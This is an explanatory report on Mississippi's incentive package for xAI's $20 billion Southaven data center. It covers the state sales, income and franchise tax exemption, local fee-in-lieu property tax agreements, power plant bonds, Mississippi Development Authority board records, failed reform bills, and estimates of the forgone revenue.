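# Mississippi's economic development deal for xAI's $20 billion Southaven data center

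## What was announced in January 2026 and who agreed to what

Elon Musk's artificial intelligence company, xAI, owns MACROHARDRR, a data center in Southaven, Mississippi, and wants to use it to train AI models. Governor Tate Reeves announced the project on January 8, 2026, valuing it at more than $20 billion and calling it the largest economic development project in the state's history. Public support comes through several separate decisions: a state tax exemption, reduced local property taxes, bonds for a power plant, and environmental permits. State officials had made several of those decisions before the announcement, and the governor's press release did not include their cost to the public.

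### The company and its Memphis cluster

Musk founded xAI in 2023. Its best-known product is Grok, a chatbot available on his social network X. DeSoto County News reported that xAI merged with Musk's rocket company SpaceX in 2026, and the AI business now goes by SpaceXAI.

Training a large AI model takes many thousands of chips working together, which gives a company reason to put its data centers close to one another. xAI started in Memphis, Tennessee, where it opened its Colossus data center in 2024 on what xAI's *Fact V. Fiction* calls the Electrolux site. By the end of 2025 it was building a second one nearby, Colossus 2. According to *xAI's Colossus Cluster*, in the newsletter Measured AI, the company is betting on speed by moving into existing buildings and generating its own electricity, because it considers the grid too slow.

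Southaven suited that method. The city is in DeSoto County, in Mississippi's northwestern corner, just across the state line from Memphis. xAI went there first for electricity and then for a data center. In the summer of 2025, Mayor Darren Musselwhite said the company would reuse a long-vacant Duke Energy facility to power its AI operations, according to DeSoto County News' *Musselwhite comments on xAI expanding operations to Southaven* (2025). On December 30, 2025, Musk wrote on X that xAI had bought a third building in the area. Bloomberg's *Musk's xAI Buys Building to Expand 'Colossus' Data Center* (2025) cited a report by the news site The Information that the building was in Southaven, next to Colossus 2. By the time of the governor's announcement, xAI already had a power plant site in the city and a large data center under construction beside its new purchase.

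### The announcement of January 8

xAI was retrofitting the building and expected to start operations in February 2026, according to the Office of Governor Tate Reeves, in *Tech leader xAI investing more than $20 billion in Southaven* (2026). The building has more than 800,000 square feet and stands on Stateline Road, SuperTalk, a Mississippi radio network, reported. Reeves promised "hundreds of permanent jobs." xAI's chief financial officer, Anthony Armstrong, spoke for the company at the event; Musk stayed away and supplied a written statement.

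The governor's office wrote that Mississippi had approved xAI for the state's data center incentive and that the city and county were helping through "fee-in-lieu agreements," which reduce property tax. It did not mention the bonds for the power plant, which the state had approved almost three months earlier.

The office also published a fact sheet that described environmental responsibility as a "core commitment" for xAI, according to an Associated Press report in Newsday. The NAACP and the Southern Environmental Law Center had already objected to air pollution from xAI's operations in Memphis, and more than 900 people had signed a petition by a Southaven group, the Safe and Sound Coalition, to shut down the company's local operations. The fact sheet seems not to have included the amount of tax revenue the state would give up, since the AP asked the state for that figure and had no answer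 when it published.

The governor's office wrote that the new data center would raise "the company's computing power to nearly 2 gigawatts." A gigawatt is a billion watts, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor, and AI companies measure data centers this way because electricity limits how many chips they can run. The 2 gigawatts refer to the whole cluster on both sides of the state line. Armstrong spoke of about two gigawatts "in this area," and Musk likewise gave the figure as the total that MACROHARDRR would help Colossus reach. Some local coverage, including DeSoto County News' *xAI announces record-breaking $20 billion supercomputer investment in Southaven*, attributed the two gigawatts to the Southaven site. Neither Musk nor Armstrong gave a capacity for the building alone.

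The total was also a target. In September 2026, *Musk and Colossus* (Heffernan, 2026) cited an estimate of 1.29 gigawatts for the company's Memphis campus from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing. The figure is secondhand, and Heffernan writes for a small markets site, but it suggests that the cluster had reached about two thirds of the promised size eight months after the announcement.

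### The separate agreements

The terms of xAI's deal are spread across several contracts because the company used existing programs. A reader has to piece the arrangement together from the agendas and minutes of board meetings at the Mississippi Development Authority (MDA), the state's economic development agency. MDA director Bill Cork told Corder and Tyson (2026), in *xAI investing more than $20 billion in Southaven data center*, that xAI had asked for no special tax treatment. By contrast, Site Selection's *Amazon Delivers Record Package to Mississippi* recounts that Reeves signed legislation specifically to authorize Amazon's data centers in Madison County, the previous record project.

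The state's part of the deal is the data center exemption in sections 57-113-21 to 57-113-27 of the Mississippi Code, which lifts three taxes for ten years. The first is sales and use tax, which applies to purchases, including goods bought elsewhere and used in Mississippi. A data center's largest purchases are usually servers and chips. The other two are corporate income tax, which applies to profit, and franchise tax, which applies to the capital a company employs in the state. The MDA certifies the companies that qualify and signs a performance agreement with each, setting out what the company must do in return. The agreement may include a recapture provision, or clawback, which lets the state recover the exempted taxes if the company misses its commitments. The agency has also cited legislative oversight, annual review and the state auditor's jurisdiction as further accountability measures,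 according to News From The States.

The city and county agreed to reduce a different tax, the local property (or ad valorem) tax, which local governments charge on the assessed value of land, buildings and equipment. Under a fee-in-lieu agreement, a company pays a smaller agreed sum instead. The county and city sign the agreement, and the MDA gives final approval.

An industrial revenue bond is issued by a public body for a private project and repaid by the company rather than the taxpayer. The Mississippi Business Finance Corporation, which the state created, is the issuer here, and X.AI, LLC is the buyer, so one xAI company would lend money to another through the corporation. The Mississippi Department of Environmental Quality (MDEQ) handles environmental permits separately.

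The dates below come from the Mississippi Development Authority's *Board Meeting Agenda* (2025) for October 14, the agency's later agendas, and two sets of minutes.

| Date of MDA meeting | Matter | Parties | State of the record |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 14, 2025 | Industrial revenue bonds of up to $600 million for a power plant in DeSoto County | Mississippi Business Finance Corporation, MZX Tech LLC, X.AI, LLC | Minutes record approval |
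| December 9, 2025 | Acceptance of MZX Tech as a data center enterprise | MDA, MZX Tech LLC | Agenda item; later events imply approval |
| December 30, 2025 | Fee-in-lieu agreement | DeSoto County, City of Southaven, county tax assessor and collector, MZX Tech LLC | Minutes record approval |
| December 30, 2025 | Data center performance agreement | MDA, MZX Tech LLC | Minutes record approval |
| February 24, 2026 | Further fee-in-lieu agreement | Same as the December 30 fee-in-lieu agreement | Agenda item; outcome uncertain |

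Both sets of minutes carry dates that cannot all be right. The Mississippi Development Authority's *Board Meeting Minutes* (2025) with the bond approval have November 12, 2025 at the top and October 14 in the opening line. Cork's certification at the end bears the date August 27, seven weeks before the meeting. The list of business matches the October 14 agenda item by item, down to the approval of the September 23 minutes, so October 14 is almost certainly the true date. (Even then the hour differs: 2:00 p.m. on the agenda, 9:30 a.m. in the minutes.)

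The second set, the Mississippi Development Authority's *Board Meeting Minutes* (2025), is dated January 13, 2025 at the top and in the certification but describes a meeting on December 30, 2025. Its contents match the agency's *Board Meeting Agenda* (2025) for December 30. The typist probably wrote 2025 instead of 2026, and the agency probably adopted the minutes on January 13, 2026. If so, the MDA approved the first property tax agreement and the performance agreement on the same day that Musk told the public about the building, nine days before Reeves announced the project.

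Two entries are sourced only to meeting agendas, which don't show whether an item was approved. The Mississippi Development Authority's *Board Meeting Agenda* (2025) for December 9 lists MZX Tech's acceptance as a data center enterprise. We can safely infer that the board approved it, because the agency approved a performance agreement with the company three weeks later and the governor's office reported in January that xAI had qualified.

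Approval of the further fee-in-lieu agreement in February is less certain. The Mississippi Development Authority's *Board Meeting Agenda* (2026) for February 24 lists the agreement, and the agency's *Board Meeting Agenda* (2026) for March 5 lists the February minutes for adoption, which indicates that the meeting took place. But listing an item does not guarantee its approval. In October 2025, the agency was taking up a solar company's bond application that it had tabled at the previous meeting. Neither fee-in-lieu item identifies the property, so the agendas do not show how the two agreements divide the data center, the power plant and anything else xAI owns in the city.

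MZX Tech LLC, the company in every row of the table, is an affiliate of xAI (Strebig, 2026, *SpaceXAI and Southaven agree to $40M land swap*). The state was treating the two as connected by July 2025, when the Mississippi Department of Environmental Quality sent its *Determination on Portable Gas-Fired Combustion Turbines*, a letter about the MZX Tech project, to an xAI vice president. Earthjustice, an environmental law group, refers to MZX Tech and X.AI Corp. jointly as "xAI" in its *60-Day Notice of Intent to Sue* over alleged Clean Air Act violations at the power plant site.

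The distinction still matters legally because the MDA listed MZX Tech, not xAI or SpaceX, as the company party to the performance agreement and the property tax agreements. If MZX Tech did not meet its obligations, the state's claim would be against that company first. Whether a parent company would also be liable would depend on guarantees in the contracts, and none appear in the agendas.

### What the $20 billion measures

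The $20 billion is what xAI is supposed to spend, not a grant or an estimate of the tax relief. The governor's office described it as "a corporate investment exceeding $20 billion." It is also different from the $20 billion that xAI raised from investors in early 2026, although the company planned to spend much of that money on data centers.

Neither the governor's office nor the company divided the $20 billion among building, computers and power equipment in the announcement. News reports also differ on what the money covers. The AP said it was for a data center, while SuperTalk said it was for a data center "and additional computing infrastructure in Southaven." The difference could become more important because xAI has kept expanding. Armstrong said in January that the company would do more in the area, and Harress (2026) reports in *Two more SpaceXAI data centers planned for Southaven*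 that Musk had announced two more data centers there by November 2026. Under SuperTalk's broader description, spending on those buildings might count toward the original promise.

A rough calculation suggests that most of the announced $20 billion is probably for computing equipment. Epoch AI, as cited by Heffernan, estimates the capital cost of the Memphis campus at $48.7 billion for 1.29 gigawatts and 670,000 AI chips. That is about $38 billion per gigawatt, or $73,000 per chip, which makes sense only if the estimate includes the chips. At the same rate, $20 billion would equip a little over half a gigawatt, a plausible capacity for one very large building full of servers. Renovating a warehouse would cost far less. If the $600 million bond ceiling is a guide, the power plant would account for only about 3 percent of the total.

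That affects how much tax revenue the public gives up, because a sales tax exemption saves a company the most on servers, and owners replace servers far sooner than buildings. Mississippi has exempted such replacements before. For a campus that the developer Compass Datacenters planned in Meridian, Governor Tate Reeves's office listed "software and hardware replacements" among the purchases exempt from sales and use tax.

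Officials and reporters worded the record differently. Reeves spoke of the largest "economic development project," the subheading of the announcement in the Office of Governor Tate Reeves' *Newsroom* used "largest corporate investment," and the AP reported the governor's claim as the largest private investment. All of these rank projects by the capital that companies say they will spend. By that measure, the claim holds by a wide margin. The benchmark was Amazon's Madison County project, at just over $10 billion, which Reeves said xAI had doubled. xAI's announcement also nearly equaled the capital investment for the whole state in 2025, which Cork put at a little over $21 billion, according to Our Tupelo's *Mississippi economic development director says 2025 was historic year*.

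Amazon's project would rank above xAI's by promised jobs. xAI announced twice as much investment but promised "hundreds" of direct jobs, compared with Amazon's 1,000. Both investment totals were also announced amounts, and neither company had finished building.

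## The state tax exemption for data centers

The state's main contribution to xAI's project is the data center exemption, a standing program for companies that invest at least $20 million and create at least 20 jobs. xAI announced an investment of $20 billion, a thousand times the minimum. The state does not appear to have published an estimate of what xAI's exemption will cost. At Mississippi's general sales tax rate of 7 percent, the state forgoes $70 million for each $1 billion of equipment it exempts.

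### From application to exemption

A company must apply to the MDA before it builds or acquires the buildings, under section 57-113-23 of the Mississippi Code, *Application for tax exemptions*. The application has to describe the project and its site, the number of jobs proposed, and the time the company needs to meet its investment and employment requirements. It also includes a two-year business plan with projected financial statements. The company must acknowledge that it will have to file documents every year showing that it still meets the investment and job minimums.

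It is unclear whether xAI met the deadline. MZX Tech's acceptance as a data center enterprise was on the MDA's agenda for December 9, 2025, so the agency had presumably received the application by then. Musk announced the building three weeks later. That order fits the rule, but xAI had already bought the building when he announced it, and neither the closing date nor the application date appears in the board's records. The wording might also give the MDA some discretion, since a company that buys and converts an old warehouse could argue that the conversion is the "construction" and that it applied in time for that.

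The MDA then decides whether the company qualifies. The Mississippi Code's *§ 57-113-21* sets three minimums:

- a capital investment of $20 million in Mississippi
- 20 new full-time jobs
- an average salary for those jobs of at least 125 percent of the average state wage

The average state salary was about $49,700 in mid-2026, according to Lin's Mississippi Today article *What incentives are available to data centers in Mississippi?* (2026), so the new jobs would have to pay about $62,100 on average. The investment test is much easier for an AI company to pass. Epoch AI's estimate implies $73,000 per chip, so fewer than 300 chips would be enough.

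The definition of a data center is also broad. It covers any business that uses hardware, software, infrastructure or workers to "store, manage or manipulate digital data." It does not mention AI, but training a model on a large body of text or images plainly fits.

If the MDA approves the application, it issues a certification that records the date by which the company must meet all its commitments and starts the ten-year exemption, according to the Mississippi Code's *Certification of eligibility for tax exemption* (2019), section 57-113-25. The company must also sign a performance agreement with the MDA. If the agency issued MZX Tech's certification in December 2025, the month the board approved the company's agreement, the exemption will end in December 2035.

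Finally, the MDA sends the certification to the Mississippi Department of Revenue, which puts the exemption into effect. The department has to write its own regulations for this. The contents list in the Mississippi Code's *Business Enterprise Tax Exemptions* shows that the last section of the law, 57-113-27, covers rulemaking. The legislature doesn't have to vote at any stage.

### Which taxes the state gives up

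The law defines the exempt "state tax" in four parts. The first is sales and use tax on the purchase or lease of building materials and equipment for the initial construction or expansion of certified facilities. The second is sales and use tax on the purchase of replacement hardware, software and other technology that the data center needs to operate. The third and fourth are income tax and franchise tax.

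In its press release, the Office of Governor Tate Reeves described the incentive as "a sales and use tax exemption" for computing equipment and software, and did not mention the income and franchise tax exemptions. The Associated Press reported all three exemptions in a story that The Independent published as *Elon Musk's xAI to build $20 billion data center in Mississippi*.

The omitted taxes are the less common part of the incentive. By a count that Lin cites, 38 states offer direct tax incentives to data centers, and all 38 exempt at least some computing equipment from sales tax. Kasia Tarczynska, an analyst at Good Jobs First, a research group that tracks subsidies, told Lin that Mississippi's program was "in a way unique" because companies could also escape income and property tax. (The property tax relief comes from the separate local agreements.)

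The income tax exemption could be worth very little or a good deal, and the public documents don't contain enough information to tell. It applies to the income of the certified company, MZX Tech, and saves nothing in a year when that company has no taxable income. Money that xAI earns from Grok subscriptions through another company might not qualify. MZX Tech might earn income by charging its parent to use the data center, but its profit would then depend on a price that the two related companies set themselves.

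The sales tax exemption is easier to analyze, although some purchases fall into gray areas.

Lin notes that data center owners replace servers every few years. Mississippi exempts these later purchases during the ten-year term, so a company that fills a building with chips in 2026 could replace them in 2031 without paying sales tax.

The law's exemption for initial construction and expansion covers a "purchase or lease," but its provision on replacement hardware mentions only a purchase. Under a literal reading, MZX Tech could lease its first set of chips tax-free but would have to buy their replacements to get the same treatment. Legislators may not have intended this, and the MDA or the Department of Revenue may interpret the law to cover leased replacements too.

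The exemption also depends on who buys the equipment, because it applies to tax "imposed on the business enterprise" that the MDA has certified. If another company owned the servers inside MACROHARDRR, it would probably need its own certification. Corderill LLC, for example, is renting space on the Compass Datacenters campus in Meridian and plans to put at least $100 million of equipment there, according to Trade and Industry Development's *MS* (2026). The MDA approved Corderill separately for the data center incentive, and Corderill promised at least 20 jobs, the legal minimum.

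MZX Tech is also the company behind the power plant, and the exemption covers "equipment for initial construction of facilities" that the MDA has certified. The board records do not show what the agency certified, so it is unclear whether the exemption includes gas turbines. If the full $600 million bond ceiling were spent on taxable equipment, the tax at 7 percent would be $42 million.

**Fuel and electricity.** When legislators amended the program in 2019, they also expanded a separate sales tax exemption for utilities that data centers buy, according to the Sales Tax Institute's *Mississippi Amends and Creates Data Center Exemptions* (2019). The institute lists natural gas used to generate electricity, which xAI burns in Southaven, among the exempt utilities. The exemption may be narrower than this summary suggests, because senators later tried to add electricity taxes to the data center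 exemption, which would have been unnecessary if the 2019 law had already lifted all of them. The equipment figures below don't include any savings on gas.

### The conditions and the performance agreement

Lin reports that some states' exemptions have no end date, salary requirement or clawback, while Mississippi's has all three. The MDA says it administers the incentive as a performance contract.

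The law requires every performance agreement to state the company's obligations during the exemption and to include a clawback of "all or a portion" of the exempted taxes if the company fails to meet them. It does not specify how large that portion should be, so an agreement could require full repayment for missing the job target by one position, or repayment of only a small percentage for a much larger shortfall.

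To claim the exemption, a company must also comply fully with state and local tax laws and related ordinances and resolutions. A company that failed to make its agreed payments to DeSoto County could arguably be out of compliance with local tax law and so lose the state exemption. The condition does not cover environmental law, so xAI would not automatically lose its exemption if a court found that it had broken the Clean Air Act at its power plant, as Earthjustice alleges. The MDA can add other conditions by regulation, and it could also have written one into the contract.

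The exemption belongs to the certified company, which cannot transfer it to another person, business or tax account without the MDA's prior approval. SpaceX's absorption of xAI probably did not by itself require approval, as long as MZX Tech remained a separate company and kept making the purchases. If SpaceX started buying the chips for Southaven through another subsidiary, that subsidiary would need the MDA's permission to use MZX Tech's exemption or would have to apply for its own.

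The text of the performance agreement does not appear to be public. The minutes of the Mississippi Development Authority record its approval in a single line that names the two parties and cites section 57-113-21, but they do not summarize its terms. The public therefore does not know how much MZX Tech has to invest, how many people it has to employ, by what date it has to do so, or what share of the tax it would owe if it fell short.

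These terms determine how much protection the clawback gives. The governor announced $20 billion and hundreds of permanent jobs, but the law requires the MDA to hold a company only to minimums of $20 million and 20 jobs. If the agency wrote the announced figures into the agreement, xAI has a strong reason to reach them. If it used the minimums, the company could abandon most of the project and still keep all the tax it had saved on the part it built. The MDA says this is a performance contract, but that assurance is hard to assess without knowing what performance the agreement requires.

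### Which law xAI used

Reporters have given two accounts of where this incentive came from. In the story The Independent carried, the AP wrote that Mississippi was waiving the taxes "under the incentives for data centers passed in 2024." Lin wrote in July 2026 that xAI, like the developers Compass and AVAIO, had used the standard exemption, which needs no special legislation.

Lin is right, because the MDA approved the agreement with MZX Tech under section 57-113-21, the standing program, whose current minimums date from 2019. The Mississippi Legislature's *SB2001* (2024) is a separate data center law, written for Amazon in a special session. It requires at least $10 billion of investment and 1,000 new jobs, and xAI promised only hundreds of jobs. The AP probably confused the two laws, although it listed the waived taxes correctly.

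The mistake matters because the terms differ. Amazon's sales and use tax exemption for equipment is permanent, while xAI's lasts ten years.

The 2019 amendment, Senate Bill 2271, took effect on July 1 of that year. Legislators cut the minimum investment from $50 million to $20 million, the minimum number of jobs from 50 to 20, and the salary requirement from 150 to 125 percent of the state average. They said that the change was necessary to attract more data centers and that the MDA had asked for it. Lin reports that the agency did not comment on why. According to the Sales Tax Institute, the amendment also added the income and franchise tax exemptions but introduced the ten-year limit on an exemption that previously had no specified end.

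Tarczynska says the thresholds made sense for the small projects of the time, but that the state created the program "for an industry that doesn't exist anymore." A $20 million data center that spent all its money on taxable equipment would save $1.4 million in sales tax in return for creating at least 20 well-paid jobs. A $20 billion project gets the same rate of relief with the same 20-job minimum.

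Mississippi legislators noticed the mismatch and tried to fix it three times before xAI applied. Senator Harkins proposed the first revision in *Senate Bill 3106* (2024). Representative Lamar proposed a similar one in *House Bill 1239* (2025), and Harkins tried again with lower thresholds in *Senate Bill 3168* (2025).

| | Law since July 2019 | Senate Bill 3106 (2024) | House Bill 1239 (2025) | Senate Bill 3168 (2025) |
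|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum investment | $20 million | $500 million | $500 million | $250 million for a new data center |
| Minimum new jobs | 20 | 50 | 50 | 35 |
| Taxes lifted | Sales and use, income, franchise | Sales and use, income, franchise, electricity | Sales and use, franchise, electricity | Sales and use, franchise, electricity |
| Length | Ten years | Ten years | Ten years | Ten years, with up to two ten-year extensions |
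| Outcome | In force | Died in committee, April 16, 2024 | Died in conference, March 29, 2025 | Failed March 18, 2025 |

All three bills kept the salary requirement at 125 percent. They would also have given a company 60 days to correct a violation found in an audit before it lost its exemption. The current law has no such grace period.

LegiPlex's legislative tracker, *Mississippi 2025 Regular Session All Bills* (2025), shows that Senate Bill 3168 passed the Senate on February 26, 2025 and failed less than three weeks later. The sponsors of the versions in the table may not have expected them to become law as written, because each version contains a clause that repeals it the day before it takes effect. Mississippi legislators use such clauses to force further negotiation on a bill.

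The bills' higher minimums would have excluded small operators, but the bills also offered large ones new benefits, including relief from taxes on electricity. Senate Bill 3168, the most generous, would have made a qualifying data center automatically eligible for up to two ten-year extensions if it spent another $100 million on an expansion. The bill counted hardware replacement as expansion. The Clarke County Tribune reported that the bill's author wanted to make Mississippi more competitive with neighboring states.

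The minimums in the Senate's 2025 bill would not have affected xAI, because a $20 billion project with hundreds of jobs clears every threshold in the table. The bill's extensions could have been very valuable to the company, since a large AI data center might easily spend $100 million replacing chips, which could have kept its purchases exempt for 30 years. In return, xAI would have lost its income tax exemption. The state will probably collect more sales tax from xAI under the 2019 law than it would have under the Senate bill.

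The 2026 session does not seem to have changed the terms. In late July, after the session had ended, Lin still gave the minimums as $20 million, 20 jobs and 125 percent of the average wage. Some state leaders had begun to consider more regulation of data centers, but many of them said the incentives were working well.

The current law does not extend the exemption automatically, but companies can apply for the "location or expansion" of a business, so SpaceXAI could seek certification for the two additional Southaven data centers that Musk has announced. The statute does not make clear whether each would get its own ten-year exemption. If each did, the company could keep some exemption well past 2035.

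### What the exemption could be worth

Mississippi's general sales tax is 7 percent, according to the University Research Center's *The Annual Tax Expenditure Report* (2025), an official account of the state's tax breaks. The use tax rate is the same, so without an exemption xAI would also owe 7 percent on servers it bought in another state.

The calculation multiplies the value of taxable equipment by 0.07, but that value has to be estimated. Computing equipment probably accounts for most of the $20 billion, so a reasonable range might be $10 billion, half the total, to $18 billion. The table below illustrates that range. Its last column shows what the state would collect at the 1.5 percent rate it charges on manufacturing machinery.

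| Taxable equipment | Tax at the general rate of 7% | Tax at the machinery rate of 1.5% |
|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | $70 million | $15 million |
| $10 billion | $700 million | $150 million |
| $15 billion | $1.05 billion | $225 million |
| $18 billion | $1.26 billion | $270 million |

Under the middle assumption, the state would forgo a little over $1 billion on the first set of equipment, or about $525 million a year if xAI spread those purchases over two years. The largest sales tax break on the University Research Center's list, the exemption for motor fuel, costs an estimated $516 million. The tax break on one company's purchases could therefore rival the largest sales tax exemption the state reports, at least briefly.

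Replacing equipment could push the total much higher. If xAI installs $15 billion of equipment in 2026 and replaces all of it after five years at the same price, the second purchase also falls within the ten-year term, and the exempted tax doubles to $2.1 billion. If the company replaces everything every four years, it could do so in 2030 and 2034, bringing the total to $3.15 billion. It would also have a reason to move later purchases forward to just before the exemption ended. These are generous assumptions, since xAI might replace only some of its chips or pay less for new ones. Still, an estimate that counts only the announced $20 billion could miss more than half of the cost.

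How much of the exemption counts as a concession depends on what it is compared with. Dan Diorio of the Data Center Coalition, an industry group, told Lin that sales tax exemptions for data centers belong to a long history of exemptions for manufacturing equipment. The argument is that a state should not tax what a business uses to make its product. The University Research Center similarly doesn't regard the low tax rate on factory machinery as a true tax break.

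But Mississippi taxes factory machinery at 1.5 percent, so likening a data center to a factory supports that rate, not a full exemption. Compared with a manufacturer, xAI would save $15 million per $1 billion of equipment. Compared with any other business buying computers, it would save the full $70 million. xAI's purchases are also unusually large. The center estimates that the lower machinery rate costs the state $152.7 million a year, which implies annual purchases of about $2.8 billion by all the businesses that use it. The middle estimate for xAI's equipment is more than five times that amount.

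The state exemption on equipment in Southaven may also reduce city revenue, because Mississippi shares sales and use tax with its cities. According to the Mississippi Department of Revenue, a committee created in 2026 will study how accurately the state distributes sales tax to municipalities.

The figures are also based on the assumption that xAI would have bought the same equipment in Mississippi without the exemption. State officials reject that assumption, and the University Research Center warns more generally that some activity disappears when a state removes a tax break, so the estimated cost of the break overstates what the state would collect without it. The table therefore shows the tax that the exemption waives, not the new revenue the state would have had without it.

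### What the state has disclosed

The MDA had no immediate answer when the AP asked about the cost in January 2026, and no official figure seems to have followed. Lin's article, published more than six months later, quotes several agency statements about the safeguards and purpose of its incentives but gives no cost for xAI. The state economist's office did estimate how much revenue Amazon's initial project would bring in.

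A Mississippi law should produce at least an estimate of the program's total revenue loss. The law, as published by FindLaw, requires the University Research Center to report each year on the approximate revenue lost through "all state tax expenditure provisions." The center says the report is meant to let legislators review tax breaks the way they review direct spending, because both have the same effect on the budget.

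The November 2025 edition of the report was published too early to include xAI. The data center exemption had already existed for years, but the report's summaries of income, franchise and sales tax breaks don't list it. The sales tax summary does list two similar programs, for clean energy and aerospace companies, but gives their cost as "Not Available." The report estimates the cost of the tax break for coffins and caskets at $2.8 million.

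Some of these gaps exist because the center relies largely on tax returns, and it cautions that estimates are much less reliable when the state has never collected the tax in question. The data center exemption should be easier to estimate than most, because each data center has a certification, a contract and a duty to file annual documents on its investment. The Department of Revenue also knows which companies hold the exemption, so the state could ask them for the value of their exempt purchases and multiply it by 7 percent.

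Georgia does publish an estimate. In May 2025 its officials expected to waive about $327 million in sales and use tax on data center equipment during the fiscal year. Eight months later they raised the figure to $2.5 billion, according to AJC's *Georgia’s sales tax breaks for data centers tally more than $2.5 billion* (2026). The first estimate was more than $2 billion too low, but because the state published both figures, Georgia's legislators could see that the expected cost had grown more than sevenfold while the exemption was still in force.

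## The reduced property tax in Southaven and DeSoto County

The state exemption does not cover local property tax. Southaven and DeSoto County have separately agreed to reduce MZX Tech's property tax, and state law lets them waive up to two-thirds of it. The percentage they chose to waive and the length of the agreements do not appear to be public, so any estimate of the cost has to start from the legal limits and local tax rates.

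### How property tax works in Southaven

Mississippi calculates property tax in three steps. The county assessor first estimates a property's true value, which is roughly its market value. The taxable part, called the assessed value, is 15 percent of true value for land, buildings and business equipment and 10 percent for a single-family home, according to the City of Southaven's *Tax Assessment Ratio*. The local tax rate is then applied to the assessed value. Local governments state this rate in mills, each equal to $1 of tax per $1,000 of assessed value.

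Property tax rates in Southaven totaled 121.19 mills for fiscal year 2026, which began in October 2025. The county, the school district and Northwest Mississippi Community College together charged 80.74 mills, according to DeSoto County News' *DeSoto Supervisors Approve FY 26 Budget With Millage Reduction*. The county's own rate was 34.25 mills of that. The city charged the other 40.45 mills, according to DeSoto County News' *Southaven Aldermen Approve $121M Budget, Cut Property Tax Millage Rate*. The city kept its rate unchanged for fiscal 2027, according to the Daily Memphian's *No tax increase for most DeSoto County towns* (2026).

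New servers worth $1 billion have an assessed value of $150 million, so the full tax at 121.19 mills is about $18.2 million a year. The table below shows how the tax changes with the rate. The 130-mill rate is an assumption that allows for some increase during a long agreement.

| Combined rate | Full tax on $1 billion of true value | One-third of the tax |
|---|---|---|
| 144.36 mills (fiscal 2025) | $21.7 million | $7.2 million |
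| 121.19 mills (fiscal 2026) | $18.2 million | $6.1 million |
| 130 mills (assumed) | $19.5 million | $6.5 million |

The drop between the first two rows followed a state directive to value property closer to its market price. DeSoto's assessor set valuations at 85 percent of market value, which raised them by an average of 24 percent, according to DeSoto County News' *DeSoto County Supervisors propose millage rate cut* (2025). Most owners therefore got a lower rate and a higher valuation. A company installing new servers probably got only the lower rate, since the servers had no outdated valuation to correct. The cut was worth about $3.5 million a year on each $1 billion of new equipment, before any special agreement.

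DeSoto's rates were already fairly low before the cut. The county, schools and college charged 97.58 mills, compared with an average of 118.42 in the Mississippi Department of Revenue's table of county rates, *2024-2025 Millage Rates*.

### The rules for a reduced payment

Section 27-31-104 of the Mississippi Code governs fee-in-lieu agreements. A private company qualifies by investing at least $60 million, according to the text on FindLaw. xAI's announced investment of $20 billion is more than 300 times that minimum.

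The payment cannot fall below one-third of the tax the company would otherwise owe, including school taxes. The parties may set it as a fraction of the ordinary tax or as a dollar amount. If the dollar amount is less than one-third of that year's ordinary tax, the company must pay the one-third instead.

If xAI's property tax were cut to the one-third minimum, the company would pay a lower effective rate than Southaven homeowners. The owner of a $300,000 house there owes about $3,640 a year before the state's homestead credit. The full tax on $300,000 of new servers would be about $5,450, because business equipment is taxed on a larger share of its value. One-third of that is about $1,820, half the homeowner's bill.

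The law also sets a minimum of one-tenth for certain agreements signed before July 1, 2026. Both MZX Tech agreements went to the state before that date, but the one-tenth minimum applies only to projects that also qualify for a renewable energy exemption. That exemption covers sources such as wind, water, biomass and solar, according to *Miss. Code Ann. § 27-31-46 and Fee-in-lieu of Ad Valorem Taxes* (2022) from the Mississippi Attorney General's Office. xAI's Southaven power plant burns natural gas, so the one-third minimum almost certainly applies.

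An agreement can last for up to 30 years from the date the reduced payments begin, but no parcel of land, building or piece of equipment can benefit for more than ten years. A signed agreement binds future county boards and city governments, so newly elected Southaven aldermen would have to honor the deal even if they opposed it.

The reduction can also cover leased property, and the property's owner automatically shares the benefit. The state exemption's wording on leased replacements is less clear. If a finance company owned the chips inside MACROHARDRR and leased them to MZX Tech, the chips could still qualify for the lower property tax.

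County supervisors can sign a reduced-tax agreement on behalf of the county school district, and the statute does not require the school board's consent. The Mississippi Development Authority listed no school district among the parties to the December 2025 agreement with MZX Tech. The law guarantees the schools at least their proportional share of whatever the company pays. At fiscal 2026 rates, the schools and community college would receive about 38 percent of each payment, the city 33 percent and the county 28 percent. These are shares of the reduced payment, so if xAI pays one-third of the normal tax, the schools also get one-third of what they would normally collect.

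**State approval.** The Attorney General's Office concluded that the MDA can decide only whether these agreements comply with the statute. The state's approval therefore means that MZX Tech's payment is at least one-third of the normal tax, not that the MDA considered the amount good for Southaven.

### Why the ten-year limit matters little for chips

The limit matters for land and buildings. If reduced payments on MACROHARDRR begin in 2027, the full tax on the building will be due from 2037, even if the agreement runs until the end of 2056.

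Servers are different because each replacement is a separate item with its own ten-year limit. Suppose xAI installs chips in 2027 and replaces them every five years. A 30-year agreement would cover six generations of chips, and xAI would replace each chip before owing the full tax on it.

The limit also wouldn't raise much money if xAI kept its chips for longer. The tax depends on the equipment's value each year, and an AI chip would probably be worth very little after ten years, when the local governments would again collect their full percentage.

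Exempting replacement chips may be open to a constitutional objection. Section 182 of the Mississippi constitution allows exemptions of up to ten years for a new enterprise and for each "addition thereto or expansion thereof," and a new chip that replaces an old one is arguably neither an addition nor an expansion. The objection may fail, since the legislature wrote the limit in section 27-31-104 to apply to each item. In its 2022 opinion on a renewable energy project in Tunica County, the Attorney General's Office also left it to the county board to decide whether section 182 applied.

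### The agreements with MZX Tech

The Mississippi Development Authority minutes for December 30, 2025 record approval of the first agreement but not the percentage or the term. The February 2026 agenda entry for the second agreement is equally brief.

The board probably approved the second agreement too. The Mississippi Development Authority agenda for the next meeting, on March 5, has no item for MZX Tech. A postponed agreement would likely have been on it, because the solar company's postponed bond application came back one meeting later. This evidence is indirect, though, and the board could have rejected the agreement or postponed it for longer.

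Which property each agreement covers is less clear, since the data center and the power plant would each easily exceed the $60 million minimum. The board approved the December agreement at the same meeting as the company's data center performance agreement, which suggests that the December one covers MACROHARDRR and the later one covers the power plant. But the state had approved bonds for the power plant in October, so the plant's tax agreement could just as well have come first. Each agreement might also cover a different part of the data center.

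On January 8, the Office of Governor Tate Reeves announced that the city and county were supporting "xAI's projects through fee-in-lieu agreements." Both nouns are plural, although the MDA had approved only one agreement by then. The city and county may already have negotiated the second, or the office may have been counting one agreement for each of them.

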